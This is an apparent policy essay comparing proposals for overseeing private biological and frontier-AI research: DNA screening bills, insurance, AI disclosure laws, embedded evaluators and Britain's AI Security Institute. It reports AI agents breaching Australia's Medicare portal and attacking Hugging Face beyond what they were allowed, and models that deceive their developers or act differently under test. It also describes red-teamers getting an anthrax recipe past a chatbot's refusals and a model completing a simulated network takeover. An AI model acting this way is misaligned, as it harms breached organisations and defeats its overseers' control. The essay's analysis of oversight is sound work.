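The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would cover privately funded customers too. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them at least every two years. Suppliers would have to check both the sequence and the customer. They would also need a way to detect split orders, in which a buyer gets harmless-looking pieces from several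 suppliers and joins them later. Auditors would test suppliers at random with fake suspicious orders. A supplier that broke the rules could face damages of up to $750,000, or $500,000 if the supplier is an individual.

This design addresses much of Epstein's worry about rigid laws, because Congress would impose the duty and the department would update the list of dangerous sequences. The bill also includes a faster procedure for adding a sequence provisionally, which would help if a new virus appeared.

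The bill has unusually broad support. Companies including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorse it, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined executives of DNA suppliers in calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) records that a separate House bill went to the energy and commerce committee on 31 August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term, so even a strong supporter does not seem to expect a law this year.

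In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the EU to screen orders and customers. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on a text before the act becomes law.

A DNA supplier screens orders by checking whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Even when this works, the supplier does not weigh the experiment's benefits against the risk of an escape, and with thousands of orders to fill, it would be badly placed to try.

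### Liability and insurance

Epstein's other suggestion relies on courts and insurers. If a laboratory's research harms people outside it, they can sue for compensation. The laboratory therefore needs insurance or enough money to pay. An insurer that might have to pay for the harm from an escaped virus would have good reason to ask what the laboratory does, inspect it and charge more for dangerous work.

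Epstein recognises that a laboratory could defend itself by showing that it had met accepted standards of care or could not have foreseen the accident. But he thinks a laboratory that released a pandemic pathogen could hardly claim that a pandemic was unforeseeable.

Holding companies liable for the harm they cause works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of an escape that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year, but the expected cost to the company is only $5,000. If new air filters would halve the risk for $20,000 a year, they would reduce the expected harm to the public by $50 million a year. The company would save only $2,500 a year, so it would lose money by fitting them.

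Compulsory insurance would give the company a financial reason to buy the better filters, provided that the insurer could judge the risk. If the company had to carry $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be $100,000 a year, and the insurer could afford to cut the premium by up to $50,000 if the company bought them. The United States already requires nuclear power plant operators to carry insurance and legally limits what they owe after an accident.

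Pathogens are harder to insure than reactors. A meltdown can be traced to a particular power plant, but experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A victim who can't prove where a virus came from can't win a lawsuit over it. After COVID-19, many insurers also excluded infectious diseases from ordinary business policies. A law could require companies to buy cover, but it could not make insurers offer it at a price a small laboratory could afford. Without such a law, a careless company can choose to operate uninsured.

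### A company that rebuilds an extinct virus

A hypothetical American company with only private investors wants to recreate a virus that died out a century ago, because it hopes a weakened form will make a good vaccine. The virus could infect people but is not a select agent, and its genome has been published. The company plans to order the DNA from a commercial supplier and assemble the virus in its own laboratory.

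| Rule | Who would notice | When | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | Perhaps the supplier, if it screens voluntarily | When the company orders the DNA | No |
| Federal review for all funders | Federal reviewers, if the company submits its plan | Before the work starts | Only if the reviewers publish their decisions |
| Risky Research Review Act | Nobody | – | No |
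| Canadian-style licence | The licensing agency | Before the company makes the virus | Probably not, apart from yearly accident totals |
| Cotton-Klobuchar screening bill | The supplier, if the sequence is on the list | When the company orders the DNA | No |
| Liability, with compulsory insurance | The insurer, if it asks the right questions | When the company buys or renews its policy | Probably only after an accident and a lawsuit |

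The project might fit the Paul-Peters bill's definition of dual-use research, which expressly includes reconstituting an extinct high-consequence pathogen. But the bill would not cover it, because there would be no federal grant for the board to refuse.

Officials would learn of an honest company under either federal review or licensing, but only federal review is designed for considering whether anyone should rebuild the virus at all. A licensing agency could attach conditions or refuse a licence, but it would have more experience judging laboratories than the merits of research.

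Screening depends less on the company's honesty, because the supplier sees the order whether or not the company tells the government. But the supplier would probably ship the DNA after confirming that the customer was a real vaccine developer with a suitable laboratory. A legal requirement to hold a licence would strengthen that check, because the supplier could ask to see the licence and report a customer who had none.

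None of the proposals would ensure that the public learned of the project before the virus existed. Under the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, the customer information that suppliers submit would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The Commerce Department would report to Congress each year, but the only figure the bill specifically requires is the number of suppliers that have passed inspection. Residents near the laboratory might not know about the project even if a supplier, an insurer and an agency all did.

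A public list of laboratories and the viruses they hold could help a thief, so there is a case for some of this secrecy. That risk does not justify withholding how many projects were approved and how many were refused.

### Vague definitions

Scientists and companies worry that they will not know what the rules cover. The July 2026 policy counts research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but two virologists who agree that the chance is 1% could disagree about whether that is trivial.

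Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained on 2 October that DNA suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not yet been published. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain a list of dangerous sequences and an algorithm for identifying them. This should help, but the policy makes NIST's work subject to available funding.

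Vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a grant condition because a scientist who misreads the law may go to prison rather than just lose money. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that people cannot reasonably understand. Epstein's proposal would therefore work best with a clear list of pathogens, but a list can miss a newly designed virus. Congress could reduce this problem by making it a crime to hold listed pathogens without a licence or to ignore an official order to stop. It could also require companies to consult an agency before starting experiments that are harder to classify.

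### Cost and lost research

Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (Infection Control Today, 2026). He was commenting on the July policy, but his concern would apply with more force to rules for every laboratory. A company might abandon a promising antiviral if it had to wait months to learn whether a resistance study was legal.

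Better training and facilities would make accidents less likely in laboratories that try to work safely. They would do little about a laboratory that hides its work, and private companies might not receive any of the funding for them. Licensing and inspection can be combined, as they are in Canada.

A universal rule could spread the cost of screening more fairly among DNA suppliers. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. If every supplier has to screen, none can undercut the others by skipping it, which probably helps explain why large suppliers support the Senate bill. The bill would also allow faster checks for established institutions and exempt harmless products from customer screening.

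*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules they must follow, among the challenges for screening policy. Large suppliers already have screening systems, so they might support requirements because new competitors could not afford to meet them. NIST could limit that risk by testing impartially whether companies' screening software catches dangerous orders.

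### Trade secrets

A DNA order can reveal what a drug company is working on months before the company files for a patent, so companies have good reason to keep their orders private. The Senate bill would require suppliers to share information about suspicious orders in a form that protects customers' privacy. The July policy also lets agencies treat reports of privately funded research as proprietary.

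These protections make companies more willing to cooperate, but if an agency misjudged a project, outside scientists could not point out the mistake, and only a few officials could correct it. As a compromise, an agency could publish a summary of each approved project after a few years, when most of the commercial value had gone, and withhold any method that was still dangerous. None of the American bills described here includes such a rule.

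### Work that moves abroad

A company could avoid American rules by doing its experiments in another country. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that customers could also avoid American screening of DNA orders by using suppliers in more permissive countries, and reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. It proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Both countries would benefit, and the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

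The Cotton-Klobuchar bill tries to deal with imports by covering anyone who sells to customers in the United States, including foreign suppliers. Hopkins expects access to the American market could lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. That seems plausible for large companies that want American customers, but a small foreign supplier that ignored the law would be much harder to punish. According to Homeland Security News Wire, American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and synthetic DNA looks like any other clear liquid or white powder.

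The bill would not require American suppliers to screen orders from customers abroad, although export controls cover some dangerous material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the final law to also cover foreign customers. Without that change, the company in the example could move its laboratory overseas, keep buying from the same American supplier and avoid the new check.

No one knows how many companies would move abroad to avoid oversight. Relocating a high-containment laboratory is expensive, a vaccine developer that wants to sell in the United States still has to satisfy the FDA, and local rules have not driven the industry out of Boston and Cambridge. The companies most likely to leave would be those with the most to hide, and a national law could not stop them once they had left.

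## Proposals for opening private AI research to outside checks

A laboratory that wants to recreate a virus usually has to order DNA, so the supplier may notice, but an AI company can build and use a dangerous model on its own computers without ordering anything that would reveal the work. Proposals for AI therefore rely on companies to report what they find or let outsiders in. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require reports, while outside evaluators still work mostly by invitation.

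### Three laws on disclosure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and control catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

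SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to file a statement of who owns them before operating a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The act exempts academic research at the state's universities.

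The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains what those duties involve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers can choose whether to sign the code but must obey the act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

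| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer has good reason to believe that one has happened | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
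| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

(The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Both American states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

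A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU a fine of $600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. SB 53 also provides no fine for a frontier developer that conceals an incident if its revenue is below $500 million.

Outsiders may struggle to tell which companies the laws cover, because few companies disclose how much computing power they used. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this. The state's technology department must recommend new definitions by January 2027, and the Legislature told it to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

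None of the three laws guarantees that the public will hear about a particular incident. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They promise only yearly summaries with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Signatories of the EU code publish summaries of their risk assessments where necessary, but they send their incident reports to officials.

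### Models that only the company uses

California's SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. For internal deployment, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York also requires summaries, but its regulator must agree to the schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

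The European code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, and its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company never places on the European market.

These rules let officials learn about a powerful model before the public does. But the information comes from the developer's own assessment, and the California law does not provide for inspectors to check it.

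### The Medicare breach under the three laws

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. Suppose all three laws had been in force and applied to an incident in Australia.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

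- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Medicare breach caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. It would meet the definition only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes, and opening files on a badly protected portal is not that kind of deception. So OpenAI probably would not have had to report it in California, or in New York, which copied the definition. SB 53 was already in force in July, but nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so any duty to report it would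 also have depended on whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

The European code comes closer, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. OpenAI could still argue that the Medicare breach was not serious, as Australia's deputy prime minister more or less did. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, major harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so a breach involving a few non-public statistics files may not qualify.

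If the breach had qualified under all three laws, these would have been the deadlines:

| Time allowed | Deadline if the clock started at the breach | Deadline if the clock started with OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 22 June | 15 August |
| 5 days (EU code) | 24 June | 17 August |
| 15 days (California) | 4 July | 27 August |

All three laws use something like the right-hand column. They would have required a report between 14 and 26 days before OpenAI sent its email, or earlier if OpenAI knew before 12 August. The reporting period starts only when a company notices an incident, so the laws would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed, which may have been as long as 54 of the 83 days. They also would not set a deadline for a company that misses an incident because it never reads its old records.

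If the clock started at the breach instead, OpenAI would have missed New York's deadline on 22 June without knowing that anything had happened. Such a rule would encourage companies to watch their agents closely as they work. But a company that had failed to do so would have good reason not to search its old records, since each breach it found would also prove that it had missed a deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, so this rule might have kept it hidden.

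A better arrangement is to start the reporting period when a company discovers an incident, and separately require companies to look for incidents. The European Commission's code does some of this. Signatories must monitor for incidents, check outside sources such as media reports and research papers, and make it easier for users and others to report problems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, gives the Commission's reasoning. Clues to an incident are scattered and easily overwritten, so a company that starts keeping records only after it learns of an incident may find the clues gone.

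What starts the reporting deadline also matters. OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to learn more of the facts. New York's deadline starts running once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for that excuse than California's standard of "discovering" one. Under the EU code, a reasonable suspicion is also enough, and the developer can submit an incomplete first report and then add the missing information in updates at least every four weeks.

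Even a prompt report might not have reached the people who needed it. OpenAI would have written to officials in California, New York and Brussels, but none of the three laws clearly requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into. Services Australia could have taken its portal offline in August if someone had told it. Other laws, such as those on personal data, sometimes require companies to notify victims, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

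### What different levels of access reveal

A deadline does not help with a hazard that the company has missed. Someone outside the company has to look for it, and what they find depends on how much the company lets them see.

| Access | What a tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the public model | Dangerous answers and ways round the safeguards | What the model could do without its safeguards |
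| A version with the safeguards removed | The most dangerous things the model can do | Why it can do them, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Weights | Signs inside the model of how it reaches an answer, and abilities that retraining brings out | How the behaviour arose, and what people use the model for |
| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared and what may have encouraged it | How the company uses the model and responds to alarms |
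| Internal systems, incident records and staff | Whether monitoring covers every use, and what staff did about a warning | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

Most outside tests used to take place near the top of this table. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators often received the finished model shortly before its release. That was too late to catch behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and even a perfect test of a model cannot show that on-call staff ignored an alarm about it.

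Apollo Research would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, since it sells this kind of work. The incidents of 2026 still support its argument, because testers with only the finished model could not have seen OpenAI's internal alerts or old records.

A company can also give everyone access to the weights by publishing them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) weigh the extra scrutiny this brings against the developer's loss of control in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, helped to write the framework, which makes the framework's frank account of these risks somewhat more credible. Publishing weights would not have exposed the Medicare breach, because weights contain no record of what an agent did on a particular day.

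Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum conditions for outside checks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, review two sets of standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary checklist, AEF-1, sets a baseline for independence, access and openness, but it does not require access to the development process or the people involved. Miles Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have months of deep access and could interview staff.

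### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. By December both companies had started to carry out their promises, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The six-person team has company computers and office space. According to 春夏冬's article on a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's access to tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to the headline. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture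 and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Each assessor has access for an agreed purpose rather than the general access of an employee, and the agreements include terms on redaction. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and says it meets the commitments in a White House accord the company signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, since the accord commits the company to less than Altman promised.

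Some security professionals doubt that even Anthropic's version is large enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped that other companies would do the same.

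Anthropic's review of its old cybersecurity tests lends some support to Krell's point. If only three of the roughly 141,000 runs contained evidence of a breach, evaluators would have to read about 29,000 randomly chosen runs to have an even chance of finding at least one of the three. Six people who each read 20 runs a day would need 242 working days, about a year.

Software can search every run for signs of trouble, such as an agent connecting to an outside address, and people can then read the few hundred most suspicious runs. The freedom to search company systems is therefore probably the most valuable part of employee-like access, and the investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack did not have it.

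Evaluators also cannot stop a company's work. If METR's team finds a serious danger, it can tell Anthropic and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decides what to do. Embedded evaluators improve detection and disclosure, but they can influence correction only through publicity or persuasion.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that needs a company's money or goodwill has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

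Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how hard such a rule is to apply. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is far too large to depend on one evaluation contract, but it would have much to lose by offending a business partner. It does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

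A non-profit without such ties may have few sources of income besides the company, which can end the arrangement if it dislikes a report. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged a similar concern, although they took no payment.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. One could follow New York's RAISE Act, which requires each large developer to pay a share of the cost of the office that enforces it but lets no company choose its own regulator. A state could fund evaluators in the same way and assign them to companies, so that companies could not pick the most lenient.

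### Audits that a law requires

Some lawmakers want to make outside checks mandatory instead of by invitation. An Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for annual outside audits from 2028. In California, the original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. None of these audit schemes was in operation in December 2026.

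The legal protection SB 813 offers for certification would probably attract companies, because lawsuits are expensive. But it would also make a careless certificate more harmful than none, since anyone injured by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation. If the private organisations that issue certificates competed for customers, a developer could choose the most lenient one. A register like the one in AB 1405 would help expose bad auditors, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

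AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that signatories of the code must already have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to others already known to be safe, and for developers who look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is reasonable while the field of evaluators is small, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which would at least raise the question of whether Accenture qualifies.

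### Protection for outsiders who report flaws

Most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a crime may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close her account or threaten to sue. She may study something else instead, or keep quiet about what she found.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, bases its proposals on computer security, where companies often thank and sometimes pay people who report weaknesses. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules, such as respecting users' privacy. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form to help developers reproduce and rank them. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect, because the researcher may not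 know which other models have it.

Companies could reasonably worry that people trying to misuse a model will claim to be researchers. Rules of conduct would deal with some of this, since a real researcher can report a flaw without using it to hurt anyone or publishing it before the developer has had time to respond. The US Justice Department took a similar approach to computer security in 2022, when it decided not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it was not written for someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice.

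Legal protection for outside researchers would be cheap and could greatly increase the number of people looking for hazards, but it would not help them check models that only the company can use.

### Protection for employees

Employees can see those models, and California's law gives some of them new rights. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously and tell them each month what has happened as a result.

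"Covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who saw AI agents exchanging improper messages would not qualify. Older California law would protect her if she reported a violation of SB 53, but perhaps not if she reported a danger that broke no law.

The law also limits whom an employee may tell. The California Legislature listed the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists or outside evaluators.

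A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 suggests why that could matter. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed this. What they shared is not publicly known, so either account could be right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, and evaluators will learn less from frightened staff. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may tell.

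New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The European code treats a policy of not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one sign of a healthy company.

### The White House accord and the threat to state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide points out that a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine, and that the companies still have considerable control over what an evaluator sees and what reaches the public.

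State law could make such promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company writes its promise of embedded evaluators into its framework and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The company could avoid the fine by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

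The federal government might remove that backing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and neither Congress nor a court seems to have overridden the California or New York act by December 2026. Both acts let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. A company that objects to filing reports in several states could therefore support a strong national rule instead of a ban on state ones.

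### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies object that outsiders could leak their secrets, including the weights of a leading model, which a thief could use without safeguards. When developers publish documents, California and New York let them black out trade secrets, security details and information that could endanger the public. Developers must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an official who doubted the explanation could ask what had been removed.

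Embedding evaluators in a company avoids publication but increases the number of people who could leak information. The added risk is probably small if the company already trusts thousands of employees, and smaller if the evaluators use company computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The risk grows if every developer must admit several teams and some of those teams have weak security. Evaluators who look at five competing companies would also be attractive targets for spies. However, most evaluators do not need to take model weights away, because they can run their tests on the company's machines and leave with their notes.

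### Reports without understanding

A company can obey a disclosure law while telling readers very little. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million satisfies SB 53's rule on new models by publishing facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. Larger developers must also summarise their risk assessments, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests from a summary.

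Automation makes this worse, because the people who write a report may no longer know how their system works. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while human reviewers comment less per line.

They propose that independent auditors embedded in the company test people as well as models. An auditor would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the team responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team could not use AI to answer. Its members would need to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and have a good working knowledge of the results. They would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody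 in the industry can fully explain that. A team that failed would have to pause the work, and any release that relied on it, until its members understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models.

Researchers might read more of what their agents write to avoid an awkward interview. But the interviews would take up the time of the company's busiest people, and a team could understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. The proposal is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes further development depend on whether the staff understand what they are building.

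## Rebuilding public research capacity

A law that lets inspectors into a company achieves little if no independent body has the skill and the computers to inspect it. New York's regulator, for example, will receive developers' summaries of their own risk assessments, and someone will have to judge whether the underlying tests were sound. Private auditors could do this, but most need the company's money or permission. A public body has its own budget and may also have classified knowledge of weapons, which helps it judge whether a model's advice on making one would work.

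Governments have tried to build public research capacity by testing models themselves, giving outside researchers computing time and grants, and paying for public models.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government launched its institute in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The autumn 2026 budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

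Much of the institute's work involves trying to make models misbehave. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first but gave them a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports these gaps to the developers so they can fix them.

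Accounts differ on how much the institute knows about the companies' internal work. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. These would help a tester break a safeguard but would not show where a dangerous ability came from.

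### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

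The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

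The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once someone had given it access, but left open whether it could defeat a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the equipment.

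Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to measure how often it succeeds. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A run of failures is even harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds on average once in every 20 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker with money can afford many more than ten attempts.

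Such findings also go out of date quickly. By May a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that faster trend. To follow such a trend, a government needs permanent staff who repeat the same tests on each new model.

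The institute chose the tasks and drew its own conclusions, but it needed Anthropic's consent to run the evaluation because Mythos Preview was not available to the public. If Anthropic had refused, the only evidence about the model's abilities would have come from Anthropic and the partners it selected.

### Access that others can withdraw

In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he was also prepared to consider legislation if voluntary agreements stopped working.

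In September, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testing institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

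British testers therefore need the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warns that its way of working is under threat because it cannot compel anyone to share a model. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

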